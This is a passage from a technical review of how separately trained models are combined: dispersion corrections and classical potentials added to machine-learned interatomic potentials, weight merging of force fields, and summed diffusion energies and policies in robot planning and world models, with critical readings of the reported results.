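The energies could still differ despite the similar average errors, so a more direct test would compare the PBE head without D3 to plain PBE for pairs of molecules at increasing distances. Any extra attraction in the network would be either dispersion learned from the other datasets or an ordinary fitting error, and repeating the test on the model before the shared training would help tell these apart. Dispersion could also have leaked into PFP v8, whose training data include molecules calculated with ωB97X-D, but D3 has nearly the same effect on the network as on PBE itself, which suggests that little did.

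### A liquid that became too viscous

A learned potential and a physical correction can be added correctly and still describe a material poorly. In *Overcoming sampling limitations using machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Brugnoli, Salanne and colleagues (2026) simulated a battery electrolyte that contains more lithium salt than water. They compared general-purpose MACE models with models they had fine-tuned or trained from scratch on r²SCAN calculations of this liquid. Those calculations did not include a dispersion correction. The researchers treated the D3 dispersion correction as a modelling choice and ran simulations with and without it.

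Most models underestimated the liquid's density without D3 and generally overestimated it with D3. A general-purpose r²SCAN model came close to the measured density without D3 but overestimated it with D3. It predicted a viscosity of 48 ± 16 millipascal-seconds without D3 and 105 ± 20 with it, while the measured value is about 32. D3 also worsened the agreement with X-ray measurements of the liquid's structure, mainly at large length scales.

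The arrangement of atoms immediately around each lithium ion hardly changed. In the fine-tuned model, the average number of neighboring oxygen atoms rose only from 4.26 to 4.41. A researcher who checked only these surroundings would have missed most of the effect.

The training energies contained no D3 term, so adding one is not double counting in the strict sense. The cancellation shown earlier still holds, so the network plus D3 is as close to D3-corrected r²SCAN as the network alone is to plain r²SCAN. The disagreement with experiment must come from the functional, the D3 formula, the network's errors or the simulation, not from adding the two energies. Brugnoli and colleagues point to earlier studies in which adding D3 to SCAN, the predecessor of r²SCAN, made hydrogen-bonded molecules bind too strongly. They also note that cutting off D3 at 16 Å could have affected the structure at large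 length scales.

The network's own errors also matter. Fine-tuning the general-purpose r²SCAN model on calculations of this liquid moved its density away from the measured value. Another general-purpose model, trained with a different functional, gave far too low a density even with D3. Good agreement with experiment after adding a formula can therefore come from two errors that cancel, and poor agreement doesn't prove that the formula is wrong.

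### Terms built in before training

Developers can let the network learn dispersion instead of adding it afterwards, as Batatia and colleagues did with their ωB97M-VV10 head. Without D3, this head had an average error of 7.4 kilojoules per mole for the binding energies of 23 molecular crystals, compared with 15.8 for the PBE head with D3. For different forms of ice, the ωB97M-VV10 head did worse, with an error of 80 millielectronvolts compared with 11 for the PBE head. Because the two heads are trained to reproduce different functionals, these results don't show whether learning dispersion is better than adding it.

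Developers can also build a long-range formula into the model and train it together with the network. For example, the network can predict a charge for each atom, and Coulomb's law then gives an electric energy that includes interactions beyond the cutoff. Brugnoli and colleagues write that models are only just beginning to include long-range physics. If the built-in formula covers only electric forces, adding D3 is still reasonable, but if the model also has a dispersion term, D3 would count that attraction twice. A built-in term is also harder to remove than D3, because the network has been trained to predict the rest of the energy with that term in place.

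Training with a built-in formula doesn't guarantee that the formula will have the intended effect. The electrolyte models included a standard formula for the repulsion between atomic nuclei at very short distances. But one model, trained from scratch on a small simulation box, still produced pairs of lithium ions only 1.4 to 1.5 Å apart within a few hundred picoseconds. Its training data contained no pairs of lithium ions closer than about 2.8 Å, and the network predicted a strong, spurious attraction at shorter distances. The repulsion formula contributed about 1.3 eV at 1.5 Å, too little to overcome this attraction.

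Ordinary test errors did not show which models would produce the false pairs. Models trained from scratch had slightly lower force errors than fine-tuned ones, about 30 against 33 millielectronvolts per ångström, but none of the fine-tuned models produced the pairs, including one fine-tuned on only 50 configurations. Their general-purpose starting models had presumably learned how atoms interact at short distances from data on other materials. The model trained from scratch also stopped producing the pairs when its training data included a larger box, in which lithium ions came as close as about 2.2 Å to each other.

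### A classical potential and a network with opposing forces

D3 supplies an energy that the training data lack. Zheng and Fung (2026), in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*, tried adding a formula for the same energy that the network was learning. They used the embedded atom method (EAM), a classical potential developed for metals:

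$$E_{\text{EAM}} = \sum_i B\,(\rho_i - \rho_0)^2 + \frac12\sum_{i \neq j} D\big(1 - e^{-a(r_{ij} - r_e)}\big)^2 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i$$

The first term is the energy of placing atom $i$ in the electron density $\rho_i$ of its neighbours. The researchers model this density as a sum of decaying exponentials. The second term describes a bond with depth $D$, resting length $r_e$ and a width set by $a$. The last gives each atom a constant energy that depends on its element. The other constants also depend on the elements involved, so the whole potential has a few dozen adjustable numbers, whereas a network can have millions. Its main advantage is that it keeps atoms apart at short distances, even where there are no training data.

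They fitted the potential to DFT calculations of silica, phosphorus, and crystals made of lithium, manganese, oxygen and phosphorus. They then added its energy to a neural network's and trained both together on the DFT data. The classical potential could therefore change during training, and the data determined only the sum of the two energies.

Zheng and Fung calculated the angle between the classical force and the network's force on each atom to see how the two parts contributed. The angles varied widely, and many exceeded 90 degrees, meaning the two forces partly opposed each other. This was most pronounced in silica and the lithium compounds.

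A network force that opposes the classical force may be a small correction. If the correct force on an atom is 1.0 and the classical part supplies 1.2, the network has to supply −0.2, which is at 180 degrees to the classical force. The angle would be the same if the classical part supplied 5.0 and the network −4.0, but that model would be much more fragile, because a modest error in either part would be large compared with the total. The paper reports the distribution of angles but not the sizes of the forces, so we can't tell from it whether the network is making a small correction or two large forces are nearly cancelling.

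### Stability with addition and with pretraining

The simulations provide clearer evidence. Zheng and Fung ran 5,000 steps from each of 100 starting structures and counted a run as failed if two atoms came unphysically close. They compared the network alone, the network plus EAM, and a network trained first on energies and forces calculated with EAM and then on the DFT data. The table shows the number of failed runs out of 100 for two network architectures, CGCNN and TorchMD-NET.

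| Material | Network | Held constant | Network alone | Network plus EAM | Pretrained on EAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silica | TorchMD-NET | Volume | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Silica | TorchMD-NET | Pressure | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Phosphorus | CGCNN | Volume | 35 | 39 | 22 |
| Lithium compounds | CGCNN | Volume | 89 | 100 | 2 |
| Lithium compounds | TorchMD-NET | Volume | 70 | 88 | 11 |
| Lithium compounds | TorchMD-NET | Pressure | 84 | 81 | 1 |

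For the lithium compounds, adding the classical potential was useless or harmful, while pretraining prevented most failures. For silica, adding the potential helped, and at constant volume it helped more than pretraining. Zheng and Fung suggest that opposing forces may explain poor stability in both materials, but the silica results don't fit this explanation, because the summed model was more stable than the network alone even though silica also had widely spread angles.

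Force errors did not predict stability either. With TorchMD-NET on the lithium compounds, the summed and pretrained models had the same average force error on test structures, 0.086 eV per ångström, but at constant volume 88 runs failed with one model and 11 with the other.

The pretraining data are a likely reason for the difference. The researchers made altered copies of each structure, moving the closest pairs of atoms towards each other and displacing others at random, and calculated the energies and forces with EAM. For TorchMD-NET on the lithium compounds, this produced 11,775 extra structures, many with atoms much closer together than in the DFT data. The summed model trained only on the DFT data, which did not prevent its network from predicting a false attraction at short distances, as the electrolyte model had done.

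The two models therefore differ both in how they combine classical and learned physics and in the range of structures in their training data. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the classical potential fixed and training the summed model's network to add nothing to it on the same compressed structures. If the summed model then became as stable as the pretrained one, addition itself would not explain the difference in stability.

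The angles in the pretrained model were mostly small, but this result is weaker than it seems because a pretrained network supplies the entire force, which should point roughly the same way as the classical force wherever the classical potential is reasonably accurate. In the sum, the network supplies only a correction to the classical part, and that correction can point in any direction.

Pretraining also doesn't keep the classical potential as a separate part. Once the network has trained on the DFT data, the potential's influence is spread through the network's weights. A user can switch D3 off or change its constants, but can't remove EAM from the pretrained network or change the depth of one of its bonds.

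### Merging the weights of separate force fields

Chemists often fine-tune a general-purpose potential for one molecule or material at a time, and may later want a single model for all of them. *GFFMERGE* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines the weights of the fine-tuned models into one network of the same size. Adding the energies of two such models would not work, because each already describes all the forces in a molecule, so a bond that both had learned correctly would become twice as stiff.

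Their method treats each linear layer separately. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For each specialist $i$, the program runs the specialist on its own data and records the layer's inputs as the rows of a matrix $Z_i$. The outputs are $Z_iW_i$, where $W_i$ holds the specialist's weights. The merged weights $W_M$ should reproduce every specialist's outputs from that specialist's inputs as closely as possible:

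$$\min_{W_M} \sum_i \lVert Z_iW_M - Z_iW_i \rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

$$W_M = \Big(\sum_i Z_i^\top Z_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i Z_i^\top Z_i W_i$$

The result is a weighted average in which each specialist counts most for the kinds of input that are large and frequent in its own data. Suppose a layer has a single weight, 2 in one specialist and 4 in the other. If their inputs are equally large, the merged weight is 3. If the second specialist's inputs are twice as large, it is 3.6. Neither value matches either specialist's weight. But if the layer has two inputs and each specialist uses a different one, the merged layer can keep both specialists' weights exactly.

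Solving each layer separately takes only seconds, but it doesn't account for how errors build up from layer to layer, and it doesn't cover the network's nonlinear parts. Verma and colleagues therefore fine-tune the last three message-passing blocks and the output layers on data from all the specialists' domains.

They tested the method with two general-purpose potentials, M3GNet and Orb, on small organic molecules, larger molecules, and solids related to battery electrolytes. The table compares the method's average force errors with those of plain weight averaging and of a model fine-tuned jointly on all the data. Errors are in kilocalories per mole per ångström for the molecules and in electronvolts per ångström for the solids.

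| Systems combined | Potential | Weight averaging | GFFMERGE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and uracil | M3GNet | 1.79 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Five small molecules | M3GNet | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Five small molecules | Orb | 4.06 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Three larger molecules | M3GNet | 3.43 | 1.83 | 1.38 |
| Three solids | M3GNet | 7.07 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| Three solids | Orb | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

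GFFMERGE is much better than weight averaging but consistently worse than joint training. Verma and colleagues write that with M3GNet it stays within 5 to 15% of joint training on small molecules, even for five molecules, but their figures show a gap of 23% in that case. With Orb the gap is about 50%, and with M3GNet on the three solids the error is more than three times that of joint training.

The benefit of merging is speed, since it took roughly 1/28 to 1/5 as long as joint training. When the researchers limited joint training to the same time, merging was more accurate, with an error of 0.94 versus 1.54 for joint training on aspirin and uracil, and 0.85 versus 0.97 on five small molecules.

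The paper does not give the force errors of the separate specialists, so it is unclear how much merging reduces accuracy on each molecule. It does report accuracy before and after merging for graph networks that classify items, such as research papers by subject. Two such networks, trained from scratch on different classes of the same dataset, had an average accuracy of 90.5%. Merging them without fine-tuning gave 88.9%, compared with 65.4% for weight averaging.

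### No separate parts after merging

Every weight in a merged force field can depend on all the specialists, and the final fine-tuning mixes their contributions further, so there is no separate aspirin or uracil part to inspect. Verma and colleagues did not test whether a user could find or remove one specialist's contribution.

A specialist could still be removed one step earlier, when the merged weights are calculated. The solution for each layer depends on two sums over the specialists, so someone who had kept each specialist's terms could leave out those for aspirin, solve for the weights again and repeat the fine-tuning. Only these stored terms and the original specialists can be separated, because the finished model contains no separable parts.

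Merging also has a different goal from joining components. In the spring-and-repulsion example, adding the two energies predicts how a pair behaves when it feels both forces. A perfect merger of the two models would predict pairs with only a spring and pairs with only repulsion, but its objective doesn't include pairs with both. Likewise, the merged force field is meant to match each specialist on its own molecule, aspirin or uracil, and was tested on each molecule separately. To test whether it can also combine what the specialists learned, a chemist could place aspirin and uracil in the same simulation box, calculate the forces between them with DFT, and compare the merged model's errors with those of a model trained on such mixtures.

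## Combining separately trained potentials for robot motion planning

Since the 1980s, researchers have planned robot motion by giving the goal a low energy and the obstacles a high one, adding these energies and moving the robot toward lower energy. Unlike the parts of a merged force field, the terms stay separate, so a new obstacle only requires another term. The main weakness is that the robot can get stuck in a low-energy spot that isn't the goal, such as the inside of a U-shaped wall. In *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand-written energies with learned energies of whole paths, similar to NIIP's, then added the energies of separately trained models and measured how well the sum worked.

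### How a denoiser supplies the slope of an energy

Luo and colleagues start with paths that BIT\*, a classical planner, has found around random obstacles. They add random noise $\epsilon$ to a path $q$ and train an energy function so that its slope at the noisy path equals the noise. Training minimises

$$\big\lVert \epsilon - \nabla E\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_s}\,q + \sqrt{\beta_s}\,\epsilon;\ s, C\big) \big\rVert^2$$

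Here $s$ is one of 100 noise levels, $\beta_s$ sets the amount of noise at that level, and $C$ describes the obstacles. The network also receives the start and the goal. Subtracting some of the slope from a noisy path removes some of its noise, so repeated steps turn a random path into a usable one. An ordinary diffusion model can supply energy slopes because its noise estimate points away from likely paths and is proportional to the slope of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a path at that noise level.

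The noise levels also help the planner avoid dips, because the energy is smooth at high noise and gains detail as the noise falls. In mazes with seven concave obstacles, the learned planner solved every problem, while a traditional potential-based planner solved 28% of them.

To combine two models, Luo and colleagues evaluate both slopes on the same path at the same noise level and add them before taking the step. Both slopes estimate the same added noise, so the two models share a scale. NIIP's spring and charge models were not guaranteed to share one.

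### Small and large blocks in one maze

One model learned from mazes with six small blocks, each 1 unit wide, and the other from mazes with three large blocks, each 1.4 units wide. Each test maze contained all six small blocks and all three large ones in a square 5 units wide. Luo and colleagues used 100 such mazes, each with 20 pairs of start and goal positions.

| Planner | Problems solved | Collision checks per problem |
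|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two models | 98.9% | 305 |
| One model trained on mixed mazes | 99.8% | 172 |
| BIT\* | 100% | 3,487 |
| RRT\*, another classical planner | 90.3% | 18,495 |

The second row compares the summed potentials with a directly trained model, which is the strictest grade of comparison and one that most of the earlier cases lack. The sum solves nearly as many problems as the directly trained model but requires almost twice as many collision checks.

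The number of checks is probably the better measure of the sum's quality. The planner generates 20 candidate paths, checks them against the actual maze and picks one that avoids every block, so it can solve a problem even if most candidates fail. In mazes with only the six small blocks, it needed 97 checks. The increase to 305 suggests that it rejected more candidates when the two energies were summed. Running the small-block model alone in the mixed mazes would be a useful control. Some of its 20 candidates would miss the large blocks by luck, and the difference between its success rate and 98.9% would show how much the second energy contributed.

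The only evidence for square and concave obstacles together is pictures of successful paths. With six small blocks and one large moving block, the summed models needed about 830 collision checks, while SIPP, a classical planner designed for moving obstacles, needed more than 1.7 million.

Luo and colleagues also applied a single model to more obstacles than it had trained on by splitting the obstacles into overlapping groups and adding the energies it computed for each group. With ten small blocks, this method solved 98.8% of problems, compared with 85.2% when the same network received all ten blocks at once and 99.9% for a model trained on such mazes. For two robot arms working side by side among nine obstacles instead of the five used in training, the combined energies solved 87.8% of problems, compared with 58.1% for the network on its own and 44.0% for BIT\* within its five-second limit.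 These sums test composability less strictly than the mixed mazes do, because both terms come from one network.

### Why the sum is only approximate

Luo and colleagues show that adding the energies is correct if every allowed path is equally likely. Each model then assigns the same probability to every path that avoids its obstacles and zero to all others, so the product is constant for paths that avoid both sets. But BIT\* favours short paths, so the training paths are not equally likely. Both models learn this preference, and the sum counts it twice, much as adding D3 can count dispersion twice.

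Adding noise causes another error, even if both models are perfect. Suppose each model has learned a bell curve with variance 1, centred on the same point. The product of the two curves has variance 1/2, so after adding noise with variance $s$, the correct curve for denoising has variance $1/2 + s$. But each model learned from noisy data, so its own curve has variance $1 + s$. Adding the slopes of the two curves' logarithms gives the slope for a curve with variance $(1+s)/2$ instead.

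| Noise variance $s$ | Variance needed | Variance from adding the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 5.0 |

The summed slope is too steep at every noise level except zero, by a factor that approaches two as the noise grows. Standard denoising that adds fresh noise at each step would end with a variance of about 1/3 instead of 1/2.

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) identified this error as a reason why sums of diffusion models had given poor samples, and proposed a remedy that leaves the models unchanged. The two variances in the table agree when the noise reaches zero, so the products of noisy curves lead to the right final distribution if the sampler follows them. At each noise level, the sampler takes several steps downhill, adding fresh noise each time, until the samples follow the curve with variance $(1+s)/2$. Then it lowers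 the noise.

On a product of two distributions in the plane, this raised the average log-likelihood of the samples from −6.5 to as much as 2.4. Standard denoising with the same total number of steps reached only −2.9, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. In another test, Du and colleagues combined five conditions, each fixing the position of one shape in an image. The share of images with all five shapes in the right place rose from 57% to 62%. If the network outputs an explicit energy, the sampler can also reject bad steps, and with such a network the share rose from 51% to 73%. Sampling can take five times as long as standard denoising, and computing slopes from an explicit energy doubles the computation again.

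Luo and colleagues used about ten denoising steps in the mazes, without repeated steps at each noise level. The resulting error can make paths bunch too closely together, but they are still usable because a planner needs only one path that avoids the obstacles. In a model that predicts physical motion, the same error would understate the uncertainty of its predictions.

### A condition under which adding is exact

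If one model restricts only a horizontal coordinate and another only a vertical one, the error disappears. Independent noise affects each coordinate separately, so multiplying the curves before or after adding noise gives the same result. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, proved a general version of this for the combination

$$p(x) \propto p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

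Dividing by the background distribution $p_b$ keeps the product from repeatedly counting what the models share. The proof requires that each model changes only its own group of coordinates, independently of the rest, and leaves the others distributed as in the background. The groups must also be independent of one another in the background. Under these conditions, standard denoising produces exactly the right distribution.

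The choice of background matters in practice. Bradley and colleagues trained each model on images with one object at a fixed position and combined up to nine models. With an empty scene as the background, the combination produced several objects in the right places, although the results got worse as the number of models grew. With a background model of single objects at random positions, the images often contained no objects.

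The condition can also hold after a change of variables. For example, the style and content of an image may be independent even though both affect every pixel. In that case the formula still describes the right distribution, but standard denoising may fail to reach it. In one experiment, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. More sophisticated samplers also failed, so the remedy of Du and colleagues does not always work.

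The mixed mazes don't meet the condition for standard denoising, because small and large blocks restrict the same positions along the path. Two forces that act on one particle don't meet it either, for the same reason. The maze results show that sums of this kind can still work, but each one has to be tested separately.

### Compromises between two sets of minima

A sampler can also follow a sum of energies correctly and still produce something the user doesn't want. In *Energy Generative Modeling*, for example, the samples from two summed energies formed a ring at compromise positions between the energies' minima. Those energies have no noise levels, so the error described above cannot have caused the ring.

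A compromise between models is right when they predict forces, as with the spring and the repulsion in the worked example, but it can be wrong when they produce plans. If one model's best path passes a pillar on the left and another's passes it on the right, a path between the two may hit the pillar.

To allow either option, a user can combine the energies as $-\log(e^{-E_1} + e^{-E_2})$, which is low wherever at least one of them is low. In the same study, this produced samples near both sets of minima. However, the result depends on the arbitrary constant in each energy, which doesn't affect the samples when the energies are summed. A small mismatch between the constants drew more samples to one set of minima than the other.

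In *Composing Diffusion Policies for Few-shot Learning of Movement Trajectories*, Patil, Sah and Gopalan (2024) deliberately use compromises between models to blend robot movements. They first trained two diffusion models on clusters of points centred at $(5, 5)$ and $(-5, -5)$, each with variance 1. Averaging the two models' slopes with equal weights gave samples about halfway between the clusters, roughly seven standard deviations from either centre, where neither model would have seen any data. Unequal weights moved the samples towards one cluster.

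Patil and colleagues train another model on a few demonstrations of a new movement, then combine it with models of basic motions such as lines and circles, using the weights that best match the demonstrations. By their distance measure, the resulting movements were 30 to 50% closer to the intended ones than those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone.

### Averaging two policies for the same task

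A robot policy chooses the robot's next movements from its sensor readings. A diffusion policy does this by denoising a short sequence of actions. In *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-Level Composition*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a policy that uses camera images with one that uses point clouds, which record the positions of surfaces in three dimensions. They averaged the two policies' noise estimates, using weights that sum to 1, without retraining either policy. They tried nine weightings in simulation. The table gives success rates for five of their seven tasks.

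| Task | Image policy | Point-cloud policy | Equal weights | Best of nine weightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 42% | 62% | 84% | 86% |
| Place a shoe | 37% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| Pick up two bottles (easy version) | 77% | 36% | 82% | 85% |
| Pick an apple from clutter | 5% | 26% | 13% | 25% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 76% | 12% | 61% |

The combination beat both policies when each was moderately good, but not when one nearly always failed. On the hammer task, giving the failing policy a weight of only 0.1 lowered success from 76% to 61%.

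Both policies had learned the same task, so these results show how averaging can reduce errors, but they don't test whether combining parts can produce behaviour that neither part has learned. If two noise estimates have independent errors with variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.5. If the variances are 1 and 9, an equally weighted average has a variance of 2.5, which is worse than the better estimate alone. The best weights, 0.9 and 0.1, reduce the variance only to 0.9.

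In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that some weighted combination of two estimates always has an error no larger than that of the better one, and used trial runs to search for good weights. On six simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the image and point-cloud policies had average success rates of 46% and 65%, and their combination reached 70%. Combining the point-cloud policy with RDT, a larger model that also takes language instructions and scored 40% alone, gave 72%. If the final scores come from the same trials that selected the weights, some of these gains are due to luck. On a real robot, the combination placed bottles successfully in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for the separate policies, but 20 attempts are too few to show that the combination is better than the stronger policy.

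They also tried recalculating the weights at every denoising step to favour actions that both policies support (AND) or that either supports (OR). On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, both rules did worse than the better policy in two of the three pairings, scoring 36 to 38% against its 40%. On another task, combining two policies with success rates of 2% and 3% under the AND rule gave a success rate of 48%. Running each policy alone with the same sampling procedure would show how much of this surprising increase comes from combining them.

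### Training components to specialise

Some policies contain several components from the start and add their noise estimates. Training usually scores only the sum, so nothing forces the components to do different jobs. In *Learning to Be Different*, Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the four components of one such policy were nearly copies of one another. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means that two outputs point in the same direction.

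They drew on the condition of Bradley and colleagues to add a training penalty for components that act on the same parts of the robot's movement. In simulated kitchens, one component then came to control the robot's base and another the gripper, although no labels assigned these roles. Average success rose from 17.8% to 23.2%. On RLBench, a set of simpler tasks, it went from 56.1% to 55.3% at the best penalty strength. A real arm flipped a cup in 19 of 25 attempts with the penalty and 15 without it, a difference too small to be conclusive.

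A penalty that is too strong hurts performance, because accurate control sometimes requires several components to contribute to the same movement. On 25 tasks from another benchmark, a policy with eight components succeeded 15.5% of the time without the penalty, 19.0% with a moderate one and 8.7% with the strongest. The strongest penalty also made the components most distinct.

Laprevotte and colleagues tested reuse only on a toy problem, in which two components steer a point to a goal in the plane. The full model solved every problem with or without the penalty. But a single component used for purely horizontal or vertical movement succeeded 16% of the time without the penalty and up to 97% with it. Applying such a component along each axis of a three-dimensional version raised success from 0 to 99%. The robot experiments used the components only in the combination they were trained in,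 and the researchers acknowledge that less overlap doesn't guarantee that the components will work in new combinations.

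## Exchanging parts between learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent's actions will do, so that the agent, such as a robot, can try out plans before acting. Many world models compress each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. These numbers have no physical units, and no force or velocity marks the border between, say, the robot and the floor. Developers who want exchangeable parts must decide where to divide the model, and training then determines what the signals between the parts mean.

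### Modules that are left to specialise

Early work tried to let the parts emerge by themselves. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) splits a network into several modules, each with its own memory and weights. At every time step the modules compete to read the input. Only the winners update their memories, and they can also read those of other modules.

In one test, the network read a short sequence of characters, waited through blank inputs and then reproduced the sequence. After training with 50 blanks, it made no errors with 200, while a standard recurrent network failed badly. A distinct set of modules was active during the blanks, which Goyal and colleagues took as evidence of specialisation. However, leaving most modules unchanged at each step would protect stored information regardless of what the modules had learned. The researchers did not move a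 module from one network to another.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested specialisation directly, using artificial data with known rules. In the simplest case, a label $c$ selects how to combine two inputs:

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

Researchers trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules, giving each modular network as many modules as there were rules. In the ordinary version, every module produced an answer and a confidence, and the network averaged the answers, weighted by confidence. In another version, they assigned each rule to its own module.

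The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, so specialisation was useful. The ordinary modular networks could have represented the same solution but did not learn it. Some modules went almost unused while others handled several rules, and this imbalance worsened with more rules. Choosing modules from the rule label alone helped slightly. The ordinary modular networks only slightly outperformed a single undivided network. Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings, so careful tuning might have brought the ordinary modular networks closer to those with assigned modules. Still, dividing a network into modules is not enough to make them specialise, as Laprevotte and colleagues also found with their nearly identical policy components.

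### An agent, a background and four numbers

More recent systems restrict what each part receives. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, divide a world model into an agent and a background, so that a new agent can reuse a background learned with an old one. Leaving out the random part of each prediction, one time step has three stages:

$$a_{t+1} = f(a_t, u_t), \qquad z_t = g(a_{t+1}, u_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = h(b_t, z_t)$$

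Here $a$ is the agent's latent state, $b$ the background's and $u$ the action. The agent can affect the background only through the interface $z$, which consists of four numbers. Because the background function $h$ never receives the action or the agent's state, it can in principle work with any agent that sends suitable signals.

The model also has to separate the agent from the background. Two sets of features compete for regions of the image, and the model uses a mask to draw the agent over the background. A penalty on the mask's size helps limit the agent's features to the small figure in front. Another penalty keeps the distribution of the interface numbers close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much information they carry. Cranmer and colleagues restricted the messages of their KL networks in a similar way.

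This interface works in only one direction, unlike a physical port. If a robot pushes a heavy box, the agent function $f$ has no input for how strongly the box resists. The next camera image can correct the agent's state, but no new images arrive while the agent is planning. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes the background easier to reuse.

### When a new agent can use an old background

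They prove that the frozen background will behave the same way for both agents if the new agent's interface signals have the same distribution as the old agent's after comparable histories. This is almost true by definition, since a fixed function gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The result also doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because the new scene's background might follow different laws.

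The bell-curve penalty alone isn't enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose the old agent sends $+1$ when the floor should move left and $-1$ when it should move right, and a new agent uses the opposite signs. Both sets of signals can have the same overall distribution, but the floor would move the wrong way for the new agent. The new agent's interface has to learn the old agent's signs, so the researchers train it while it is connected to the frozen background.

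The new model inherits the image encoder, the background dynamics and the decoder. It learns the agent dynamics, the interface and the reward-prediction networks from scratch. The core of the background dynamics stays frozen, but its output layers remain trainable, and a small adapter adjusts its inputs. Because of this much retraining, the procedure is not strictly a swap.

The experiments used simulated robots that walk, run or hop, with a moving floor filling most of the background. The table shows scores after 500,000 steps on the new task; higher scores are better. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two established world models without separate parts, were trained from scratch.

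| Source of the background | Walker walking | Walker running | Cheetah running | Hopper hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | – | 746 | 722 | 321 |
| Walker running | 940 | – | 566 | 97 |
| Cheetah running | 780 | 318 | – | 249 |
| Hopper hopping | 653 | 309 | 598 | – |
| None (DreamerV3) | 958 | 636 | 821 | 281 |
| None (TD-MPC2) | 952 | 662 | 455 | 194 |

Reuse worked best between walking and running, where the robot's body is the same and only the task changes. Between different bodies, the results ranged from slightly better than both baselines to much worse. Even a good score doesn't show that the background module helped, because the new model also inherited the image encoder and decoder.

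Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the inherited encoder and decoder but relearned the core of the background dynamics from scratch.

| Transfer | Reused core, 100,000 steps | Relearned core, 100,000 steps | Reused core, 500,000 steps | Relearned core, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking to running | 247 | 221 | 746 | 742 |
| Walker, running to walking | 750 | 661 | 940 | 951 |
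| Walker walking to cheetah running | 465 | 316 | 722 | 689 |
| Walker walking to hopper hopping | 0 | 21 | 321 | 167 |

The reused core usually improved early learning, but it made little difference to the final scores in three of the four transfers. The hopper is the exception, although its scores varied so much between runs (by about 100 and 215) that the gap may be due to chance. For the running walker, the control scored 742, so almost none of the advantage over DreamerV3 came from the reused dynamics. The researchers conclude that the frozen dynamics contribute to transfer. This seems right for early learning, but the final scores support it only weakly.

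Reward is also an indirect measure of how well a background module predicts, since moving across a flat floor may depend mostly on predicting the robot's own body. A more direct test would compare the floor predicted by the reused module, and by a module trained fully on the new task, with the simulator's floor.

To find out what the interface encodes, the researchers also varied one of its four numbers in a regular wave, and the predicted floor moved up and down but not sideways. Changing any of the four numbers altered background pixels about four to five times as often as foreground pixels. This ratio is weak evidence that the interface has learned to carry only background information, because the model's architecture already prevents the interface from changing the agent's state directly.

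### Video codes as a border

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, place the border between predicting what should happen and working out how to make it happen. A video predictor receives an instruction and recent camera images, and generates a short video of the robot carrying out the next part of the task. An inverse dynamics model, trained independently, infers the actions that would produce this video. The robot carries out 16 actions, and the process then repeats from a new image. (A separate framework for such models, also from 2026, has the same name.)

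The predictor passes video to the inverse model as compressed codes. Its internal values might also be useful to the inverse model, but retraining the predictor can change what they mean. The codes keep their meaning because recorded and generated video use the same fixed format. The inverse model can therefore learn from recordings and later accept codes from any predictor that uses that format. Generated codes may still contain errors that recordings don't have.

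The inverse model receives only these codes, the current image and the current position of the robot's arm and gripper. Yu and colleagues withhold the instruction and all earlier images and actions, because the predictor has already used them to determine what should happen. If the inverse model also received them, it could learn which movement usually goes with each instruction and make little use of the video. That would work on the training tasks but fail on a new one.

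Successful demonstrations also show only one way to continue from each situation. The researchers therefore reset the simulator to states from the demonstrations and ran altered actions from there, such as reversed movements, random commands and changes to the gripper. This added 56.9 hours of data to the 1.9 hours of demonstrations. The altered actions did not have to complete a task, since the inverse model only needs to learn which actions cause which changes.

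### Frozen inverse models on new tasks

For the transfer test, the researchers adapted the video predictor to each of four new simulated tasks and kept the inverse models frozen. One task was to stack bowls and put them in a tray, and another was to place a book in a holder. The other two, set in different scenes, involved turning on a stove and putting a frying pan on it. The table gives success rates. "Full context" means that the inverse model also received the instruction and the history.

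| Inverse model | Training data | Original tasks | Bowls and book | Stove tasks | All new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Demonstrations | 97.8% | 89% | 0% | 44.5% |
| Full context | Both | 92.2% | 73% | 21% | 47.0% |
| Local context | Demonstrations | 25.8% | 43% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Local context | Altered actions | 90.6% | 86% | 83% | 84.5% |
| Local context | Both | 94.4% | 80% | 88% | 84.0% |

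The inverse model with the best score on the original tasks never succeeded on the stove tasks. When it was trained on the same demonstrations without access to the instruction and history, its success on the original tasks fell from 97.8% to 25.8%. Much of its apparent skill at turning video into actions therefore seems to have depended on that context.

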